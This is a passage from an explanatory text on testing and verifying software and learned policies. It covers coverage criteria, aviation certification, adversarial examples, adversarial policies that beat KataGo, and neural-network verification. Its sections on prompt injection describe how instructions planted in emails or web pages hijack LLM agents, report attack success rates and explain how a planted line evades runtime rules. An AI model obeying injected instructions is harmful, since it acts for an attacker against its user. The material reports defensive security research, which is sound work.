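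Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix each bug as it is found, measure how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one of the six programs they analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. But even if each program's trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

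Alternatively, several teams can write the same program separately and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, a majority is wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and far more of their failures coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently. It would again take an impractical amount of testing to show that coincident failures are rare enough. Butler and Finelli calculate that versions could look independent throughout a century of testing and still fail together a thousand times as often as independent versions would.

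The argument is less of an obstacle for systems that decide rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time in the example drops to 16 days. Few real-time controllers are like this. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify are relatively modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, partly defends measurement, arguing that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that engineers who skip it where it is possible may miss chances to reduce risk.

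All these figures assume that the tests resemble real use. An attacker who chooses the inputs can make a one-in-a-billion case happen every time.

### What a test of a rule stands for

The original door controller has eight possible percepts and no memory, so eight tests show everything it does. Rare percepts are as easy to test as common ones. If fire and tampering coincide once in ten million readings, random sampling will need ten million readings on average to reach that case, but anyone who has read the rules can write the test immediately.

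Larger programs have too many combinations to test them all, so testers use coverage criteria, which measure how much of a program's structure the tests have exercised. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the criteria that aviation uses. The weakest is statement coverage, which requires every statement to run at least once. For the door's badge rule, "if b and not t, unlock", a single test with a valid badge and no tampering is enough. That test would also pass if the programmer had forgotten about tampering. Decision coverage requires the rule's condition to come out both true and false. Adding a test with no badge achieves this but still doesn't check the tampering condition.

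Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, adds the requirement that each condition must be shown to change the outcome by itself. The badge rule needs three tests:

| Test | Valid badge (b) | Tampering (t) | Does the rule unlock the door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the badge, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in tampering, so the condition that differs must be what changed the outcome in each pair. Together, the three tests detect an "or" in place of the "and", a missing "not", and the omission of either condition.

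The three tests can miss mistakes. Suppose the programmer wrote a rule that unlocks the door when exactly one of b and t is true. This rule passes all three tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. But it also unlocks the door when the sensor reports tampering and nobody has a badge, and only a test of this fourth combination would reveal the error.

Accepting this gap keeps the number of tests manageable. A decision with n independent inputs has 2ⁿ combinations, but MC/DC typically needs only about n + 1 tests. In a sample of code from five airborne systems that Hayhurst and colleagues cite, about four in five logical expressions had a single condition, but two expressions had at least 36. Testing all 69 billion combinations of 36 inputs would take almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second, while MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

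Coverage can also reveal code that shouldn't be there. A coverage report on the tampered vacuum cleaner's thousand-step tests would show that its extra rule never fired, and someone would have to explain why the rule exists.

The lockout bug would show up similarly. Suppose the badge rule now reads "if b and not t and c < 3, unlock", where c counts refused badges. To show that the count matters, MC/DC requires a test in which somebody presents a valid badge when c is 3. But the faulty program resets c to zero before it checks the rule, so no sequence of badges can produce that case. Testers who try to complete the coverage will find the bug, unless they test the rule in isolation and set c by hand.

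Coverage does not detect rules that are missing altogether, such as the door's forgotten "otherwise, lock", so Hayhurst and colleagues insist that testers write their tests from the requirements and use coverage only to see what those tests left out. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the coverage requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

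### Why running every line of a network shows so little

A neural network's program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU. Any input runs every line, so one test achieves complete statement coverage. A tester learns almost nothing about the network from this, because its behaviour depends on the weights, and the same lines would run if the weights were random.

Pei and colleagues proposed a substitute, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). It is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates, meaning that the unit's value exceeds a chosen threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls it the counterpart of statement coverage. Neuron coverage does at least distinguish between test sets. The 10,000 images in a standard test set of handwritten digits activated between 58% and 84% of the units in three networks,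 which suggested that even a large test set leaves parts of a network idle. *DeepXplore* also used the measure to search for new inputs on which several networks disagree.

However, a unit that has been active once may still behave unexpectedly later. In the door's two-unit network, one test with a fire, a valid badge and no tampering activates both units, so neuron coverage reaches 100%. The test doesn't reveal that the door also opens when there are weak signs of fire, strong signs of tampering and a valid badge. No requirement specifies what value either unit should have in that case. Each condition in the badge rule stands for something the designers wanted, so testing the condition also tests their intention, whereas activating a unit doesn't.

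Most of the evidence on coverage measures is unfavourable. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that they were not a good indicator of how many faults a subset of test inputs detects. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reported that coverage-guided searches are less effective than methods that use the network's gradients to find errors directly. However, retraining on the errors found by gradient methods did not repair those found by coverage-guided searches, so the two kinds of search apparently find different defects.

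In 2023, researchers tried to improve the measure with NLC, a criterion that uses the spread of the units' values instead of a threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score can go down when testers add tests. If two tests give a unit the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers avoid such drops by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

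Results for language models are similar. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on models including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than harmless noise did. The criteria were much better at detecting variety. In 30 of 33 configurations, they correctly ranked test sets by the number of categories they contained. They also helped somewhat in finding errors. When Ren and colleagues randomly altered sentences in ways meant to keep the meaning, such as swapping in synonyms, 15.9% of the new sentences changed the model's answer. When they kept and built on the alterations that increased any of three coverage measures, this rose to 20.5%. With neuron coverage alone, it was only 16.0%.

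Neuron coverage is a reasonable way to notice that a test set is too uniform, but high coverage is not a reason to trust the network.

### From one success to the next

A stateless rule list gives the same action for any two percepts that satisfy the same conditions. A language model may answer two questions differently even if people would consider them equivalent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model that can answer an easy question answers it every time.

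Kelly and colleagues' benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that keep the same logic but might rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout of a picture. Typical tasks are counting the mugs without steam above them in a photograph, or reading the colours of letters in a neon sign. A family was included only if at least three out of four people solved the original. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, and estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four prompts four times.

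The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On a stricter measure, which required every answer to be right, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The real scores are higher because errors are concentrated. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. This affects the 3/n rule, because 100 prompts run six times each provide less evidence about new prompts than 600 different prompts would.

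Success on close variants also didn't show that a model could handle the whole family. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any errors had them on only one of the four prompts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 runs of that variant, and 11 on the other three combined. A vote among separately built systems would therefore have been a poor defence, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

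These scores don't estimate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, and the models had no tools. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so an agent that reads only text may do better than the overall scores suggest, and a door controller that depends on a camera may do worse.

### What a change can break

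Changing software after it has been tested can cause a regression, which is a failure in something that worked before the change. With hand-written rules, engineers can often work out which cases a change could affect. Adding the lockout rule to the door controller can affect the action only when c is 3, which covers eight of the 32 cases, so the team can rerun the tests for those eight and keep the results for the other 24. This is harder when rules affect one another through shared memory, as XCON's did, but engineers can still trace the effects of a change from the rule they added or edited.

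Training adjusts weights that many outputs share. The one-unit version of the door's network shows how a repair in one place can cause damage in another:

h = max(0, b − t + 2f), and the door unlocks if h is above 0.5.

With a valid badge and a weak tampering signal of 0.3, h is 0.7 and the door opens. Suppose the owners want it to stay locked, and retraining achieves this by changing the weight on t from −1 to −3. Now h is 0.1 and the door stays locked. But in a fire with a full tampering signal, the door used to open because h was 1, or 2 with a valid badge. After retraining, h is 0 in both cases and the door locks people in. The repair would look successful on a test set that contained only badge and tampering readings.

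The development of the ACAS Xu networks provides a measured example. Julian and colleagues found that their first set of 45 networks reversed the direction of a turn too often, so they changed the training data and retrained, and later changed the training target and retrained again. The results over 10 million simulated encounters were:

| Networks | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal | Encounters with a split advisory |
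|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After the first change | 1.56 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
| After the second change | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

Reversals and near-collisions became rarer, but alerts became more common, and so did split advisories, which stop too early so that the system has to alert again. Overall this was an improvement, and it brought the networks closer to the table they imitate. The changes also affected behaviour other than the behaviour that prompted them. In the first change, Julian and colleagues removed a penalty that applied only in a band of states, and the networks' scores became more accurate outside that band too.

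A new version of a language model can also be more reliable than its predecessor at one reasoning setting and less reliable at another. At their highest settings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on Kelly and colleagues' strict measure, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 83.4%. At the low setting, which gives a model less time to reason, the older model dropped 2.5 points to about 81%, while the newer one dropped at least 18 points, to about 74% or below. Scores in this range have margins of error of six or seven points, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a company that upgraded because of the score at the highest setting, then ran the model at the cheaper low setting, could have ended up with a less reliable agent.

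Retraining produces a different function, so the count n in the 3/n bound goes back to zero unless there is a proof that the new weights preserve the old successes. Engineers can still rerun the old test inputs to catch regressions. A computer can compare versions of the ACAS Xu networks at every grid point of the table, but there is no such list of inputs for an LLM agent.

### How aviation certification treats the difference

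Airborne software must satisfy certification authorities before it flies, usually by following the DO-178C standard. The standard requires developers to trace each requirement through the design to the code, and to link the requirements to tests. An auditor can then ask why any line exists and which test checks it. The required coverage depends on how serious a failure would be. Hayhurst and colleagues describe the levels for the previous edition, DO-178B, and DO-178C keeps them. Level C requires statement coverage, Level B adds decision coverage, and Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, adds MC/DC.

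Under this scheme, developers show that they followed a demanding process, that the tests cover the requirements, and that every part of the code has an explanation. They don't demonstrate a failure rate of one in 10⁹ hours, which Butler and Finelli considered out of reach.

A neural network could technically satisfy these rules while defeating their purpose. A developer can trace the loop that multiplies inputs by weights to a requirement and cover it with one test. But the developer can't point to a requirement that explains why a particular weight is 0.31 instead of 0.29, or to a test that checks that weight by itself.

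The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this with learning assurance, which means examining the process that produced the weights, since nobody can justify them one by one. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, control the training, and test the result on data not used in training. They trace requirements to data and measured performance instead of to lines of code. EASA's *Concept Paper*, now in its second issue, gives guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 applications, which assist people or work alongside them, but not for more autonomous systems. EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to identify concrete ways of complying.

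Learning assurance makes the tests more representative, but the evidence about performance is still mostly statistical. If developers test the network on 100,000 independent examples held back from training and it gets every one right, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000. That limit holds only while the aircraft operates in conditions like those in the data.

An industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is taking longer than planned. Two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. EUROCAE at one stage planned to publish it in December 2025. It released a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and in the same month a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the new target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still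 listed ED-324 as under development.

Companion documents that are also unfinished cover some of the hardest issues. EUROCAE lists a draft on the information security of AI-based systems, targeted for December 2026, and an analysis of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning, targeted for June 2027.

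## When an adversary chooses the percepts

Learning assurance produces evidence about how a system behaves in the conditions its developers expect. An attacker can search for inputs that make the system fail, whether outside those conditions or rare within them, and then supply those inputs. Safety testing estimates how often a policy fails on inputs from some distribution, usually one that resembles normal use. For security, a defender needs to know whether the policy fails on any input an attacker can produce, and how much effort it takes to find one.

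Testing measures average-case performance, but an attacker exploits the worst case. How bad the worst case is depends on X, the set of percepts the attacker can produce. Someone outside a locked door may be able to present badges and shake the lock but not set off the fire alarm, and an opponent in a board game can make only legal moves. X can also contain inputs that would practically never occur by chance, such as a camera image with tiny, carefully chosen changes.

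### Finding one failure in a billion

Suppose the door controller gets 30 yes/no readings, which gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible percepts, and a learned policy wrongly opens the door on exactly one of them. A tester who tries a million random percepts has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. To find it with 95% probability, the tester needs about 3.2 billion random tests.

Now suppose the policy computes a score that happens to equal the number of readings that match the fatal percept, and opens the door when the score reaches 30. An attacker who can see the score starts from any percept and changes one reading at a time, keeping each change that raises the score. This opens the door within 31 queries. An attacker who sees only whether the door opens needs about half a billion tries on average. Either attacker can then reuse the percept every night.

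Real networks are more complicated than this, but their scores usually do change gradually with their inputs. Training relies on a similar property, because it works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. An attacker who has the weights can hold them fixed and work out how a small change in each input would affect the action. Let S be the score for unlocking minus the score for locking, and let gᵢ be the slope of S with respect to input i. Changing each input by a small amount δᵢ changes S by roughly

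g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + ... + gₙδₙ.

If each of the n inputs can move by at most ε, S can increase by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its slopes. This happens when every input moves by ε in the direction that raises S. Random changes mostly cancel out, and if all slopes have the same size, they typically change S by a factor of √n less.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If the slope of S with respect to each number has size 0.01, and each number can move by one brightness step out of 255, a guided change raises S by 5.9, while a random one typically shifts it by 0.015. A policy that prefers "lock" by a margin of 3 would pass any realistic number of these random tests but fail on the guided change. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to such inputs, called adversarial examples, in 2013. Unlike planted backdoors, they arise unintentionally from training.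 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the explanation above a year later.

Attackers without the weights can estimate the slopes from repeated queries. They can also develop an attack on a similar network and try it on the target. Many proposed defences stopped the attacks their designers had in mind but failed against new ones. *Position* (2025) describes this cycle. Adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data, countered attacks that take a single step along the slope, and researchers then developed attacks that take several steps. A proof that no change up to a given size can flip the decision on a given input would end the cycle for that input and size.

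### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go looks like a favourable case for a learned policy. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. An attacker can only place a stone or pass. The best programs are far stronger than any human, and they train by playing against themselves, so they constantly face an opponent playing to win.

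In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary started with random weights and played against frozen copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it couldn't see the network's weights. Since a random player would lose every game and have little to learn from, the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

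The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a written rule that forbids KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the modified program.

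The researchers repeated the search against the modified program and found a different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a level at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Visits measure how many positions the program examines. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

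This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs, so its wins don't come from general skill at Go. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Self-play had made it accurate in the positions that strong players reach, and strong players rarely build rings. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer says the network seems to apply shortcuts that work for ordinary groups but fail when a group loops back on itself.

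Humans can use the attack too. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, apparently played good ordinary Go when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, and he needed a two-stone head start (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026).

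KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which mostly combines information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. The table compares each program's results against an attack it had faced before (for the transformer, the original ring attack) with its results against a newly trained one.

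| Defence | Games won by the earlier attack | Games won by a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule against early passing | 0 of 1,000 | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| Ring positions in training, up to May 2023 | 0 of 50 at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

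The new attacks on the three learned defences were all variations on the ring, and a human player hardly needs to think about the differences. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This attack beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched further.

The defences did increase the compute needed for an attack in some settings. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program from the nine-round experiment, beat that program 81% of the time at 512 visits but only 4% of the time at 4,096. Another adversary used 26% of the program's training compute and still won at 65,536 visits.

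Network design may help as well. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the estimated probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games and did not train a new adversary against their network. The defences in the table also did well against old attacks, so the improvement may not hold against new ones. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the previously misjudged positions correctly. He still considers the problem unsolved, because rings can combine with other features of a position in too many ways for training examples to cover.

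### Instructions hidden in data

An LLM agent receives its user's request and the web pages, emails and files it reads as one sequence of tokens. Markers show which part came from whom, and training teaches the model to give priority to its user. But this is a learned tendency, so if an email contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the agent's tools, because the agent uses them on the attacker's behalf.

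Many researchers measure vulnerability to prompt injection with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. An attacker plants an instruction in data that the agent will read, and a program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's action. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, researchers report either the share of attacks that succeed or the share of cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

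*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on language tasks from ten data sets and on agent tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. It compared attacks that have a fixed set of goals with attacks whose goals are close to the user's own. For example, if a user asks for an announcement of a workshop at 10 a.m., the second kind of attacker might try to make the model write 11 a.m. rather than abandon the task. Every model failed more often when the attacker's goal was close to the user's, on both language and agent tasks. On language tasks, the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points higher for errors like the wrong time than for the fixed goals. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, this share rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. The models had apparently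 learned to reject requests that looked out of place, which is only part of what their developers wanted.

Tests with a fixed list of attacks can also make a defence look better than it is. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns of a "false sense of security" when a defence succeeds by refusing anything that looks suspicious. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the defence, reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

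An attack's success also depends on how specific the user's request is. On banking tasks, adapted attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left most decisions to the agent and 13.9% of the time when they specified exactly what to do.

Developers publish their own measurements, but they are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, Anthropic's May 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.8 gives a per-attempt success rate for attacks on a browser agent of 31.5% without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks that arrive through connectors to other services, and scores robustness instead of attack success.

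The success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a Claude Opus 4.6 agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

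*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for the earlier Opus 4.5, which show that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The lower observed rates suggest that some scenarios resist repeated attacks while others fail quickly. An attacker who can choose among many targets would concentrate on the weak ones.

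Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios under similar attacks, but the rule doesn't cover attacks nobody has invented yet. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

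### Getting around written rules

Attackers have spent decades evading hand-written rules in network security. A signature-based intrusion detection system checks network traffic against a list of patterns from known attacks and raises an alarm when one matches. Its rules are precise, readable and easy to update. Many rule sets are public, so attackers can read them too and test altered attacks on a private copy of the system until one gets through. If the list is secret, they can still infer much of it by watching what gets blocked. The list also has no signature for an attack that nobody has seen before.

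Some gaps affect many rules at once. In 1998, Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that a monitor and the computer it protects can reconstruct different messages from the same packets, for instance when fragments of a message overlap. The monitor then checks text that the target never receives. They evaded all four popular monitors they tested, even though every rule was correct, because each rule relied on a percept that the attacker could manipulate.

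Rules for LLM agents have similar gaps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules, such as "no payment without prior approval", to recorded AgentDojo runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs, partly because the recordings contained no approvals. In an early version, the text "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools.

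Kekatos and colleagues also tried rules that check where a value came from, such as the recipient of a payment. An attacker could defeat a simple version by planting one line in the data the agent reads, which worked on 94–99% of the runs that the rule would otherwise have flagged. They changed the rule to require that the value come from the particular lookup that is supposed to produce it. In their tests, this stopped the evasion without missing more attacks or flagging more harmless runs.

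### Why anomaly detection struggled in networks

Since signatures miss new attacks, researchers proposed training a detector on normal traffic so that it raises an alarm when traffic looks unusual. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators rarely used such systems despite extensive research on them.

They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. Normal traffic varies enormously, so a new application, a faulty router or a popular video can look unusual.

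Errors also have serious consequences in this setting. Suppose a network has 10 million connections a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector catches all ten while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. Analysts get about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a thousand is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

Even a correct alarm may not help much, because an operator who learns only that traffic is unusual still doesn't know whether there is an attack or what to do about it. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. When a signature raises the alarm, the operator usually knows which attack it was written to detect. They also noted that researchers lacked realistic public data, so good laboratory results were weak evidence of how a detector would perform on real networks. They advised researchers using machine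 learning for security to pick a narrow task, understand the threat and examine why a detector gives the results it does.

Researchers have since released newer data sets, but in 2021 Gints Engelen and colleagues found errors in the construction and labels of a popular one, CICIDS2017. In 2022, Daniel Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security and found at least three methodological problems in each. That same year, Arthur Jacobs and colleagues extracted decision trees from published network-security classifiers, much as VIPER does for policies. The trees showed that some classifiers relied on accidental features of the data set instead of signs of an attack.

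Sommer and Paxson's advice to narrow the task has held up well. Classifiers trained on examples of both malicious and harmless files are now a standard part of antivirus software. Language models can narrow the semantic gap by explaining an alarm in words, but they read text that attackers may have written, which exposes them to prompt injection. Attacks are still rare, so a general anomaly detector still needs an extremely low false alarm rate to keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones.

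### What it costs to find a gap and to close it

How hard it is to find a gap in a set of rules depends mainly on whether the attacker can read them. Someone who can read the door's rules will find the missing "otherwise, lock" in seconds, but so will the designers, who can run a completeness check before they install the lock. An attacker who sees only whether the door opens learns little from a rule that almost matched. Reading a learned policy is much less useful, but attackers can often search it efficiently if they can query its scores. The first ring attack on KataGo took thousands of days of computing on a high-end graphics processor, but people could then carry it out by hand.

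A gap in a hand-written rule, such as the "ack" pattern, often affects only that rule. A gap can affect many rules if they share an assumption about the percepts, like the one Ptacek and Newsham exploited. In a learned policy, one gap is usually a sign of more. The ring attack had many variants, and without retraining it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero, another strong program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

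Rules are easy to repair in a small set, where somebody can change a line and check all the cases again, but repairs take much more work in a large, entangled set like XCON's. Repairing a learned policy against one known attack is also fairly easy. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. But after retraining, the statistical evidence from earlier tests no longer applies to the policy.

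Defenders can also confirm some repairs to rules by reasoning about them. The rule against early passing guarantees that KataGo won't lose through the passing trick, whatever the opponent does, even though a neural network chooses the rest of its moves. No comparable argument exists for the ring positions. Researchers can only train another adversary and see whether it wins, and a failed attack is weak evidence that the defense works. In the nine-round experiment, three of the defended versions held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the final adversary beat all three.

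## Proving limits on a single decision of a neural network

Unlike a failed attack, a proof covers every input in a stated set. For a single decision, the problem is to determine whether the network f maps any input in a set X to an output in a set Y of forbidden outputs. Any such input is a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that steers by laser distance readings. X contains a typical reading with an obstacle straight ahead and every reading within a fixed sensor error of it. Y contains every output in which "forward" scores at least as high as both "left" and "right". If the property holds, no reading in X makes the robot drive forward. Proving that a series of such decisions cannot end in a crash is a separate problem.

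### Why no method is fast on every network

If each ReLU is fixed as either on or returning zero, a network computes only weighted sums, so linear programming can quickly check whether any input reaches Y. The difficulty is the number of on/off patterns, up to 2³⁰⁰ for one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known algorithm finds one, or rules one out, quickly in every case. Their argument turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of n clauses such as "a or b or not c". Give the network one input per letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and write "not c" as 1 − c. For a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

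1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The sum of these expressions reaches n exactly when every clause is satisfied.

The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the network needs a second output that detects this. It can sum x − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) over all inputs x, since each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If a verifier could quickly decide whether the first output can reach n while the second is zero, it could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

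This is a statement about the worst case. Many networks that people actually train are much easier.

### Bounding and splitting

Suppose a door has two sensors with readings x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and it opens only if

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the difference between the two readings, so it never exceeds 1 and the door stays shut. A verifier has to establish this by a method that also works on networks nobody can read.

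The method that requires the least computation is bound propagation, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1, as does the other ReLU. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too loose to show whether y can exceed a threshold of 1.5. The bound is loose because the method treats each ReLU separately and ignores the fact that they can't both be active at once.

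Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ recovers it. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU returns zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU returns zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Both cases rule out 1.5, and together they cover every input, so the door never opens. Branch and bound repeats this as often as necessary:

1. Compute bounds for the current region. If they exclude Y, that region is finished.
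2. Otherwise, try some inputs from the region. If one of them produces an output in Y, report it as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat for each half.

Verifiers can split on the state of a ReLU, as above, or on the inputs. Halving the range of each sensor gives four smaller squares, and simple interval bounds give y ≤ 1 on each. Splitting inputs works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, because halving every range gives 32 boxes. Halving every range for an image of 150,528 numbers would give 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes, so verifiers of image networks mostly split on ReLUs.

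Better bounds reduce the need to split. Instead of a range, the verifier can carry a formula. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1) ÷ 2. Using this line for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) ÷ 2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1) ÷ 2 = 1,

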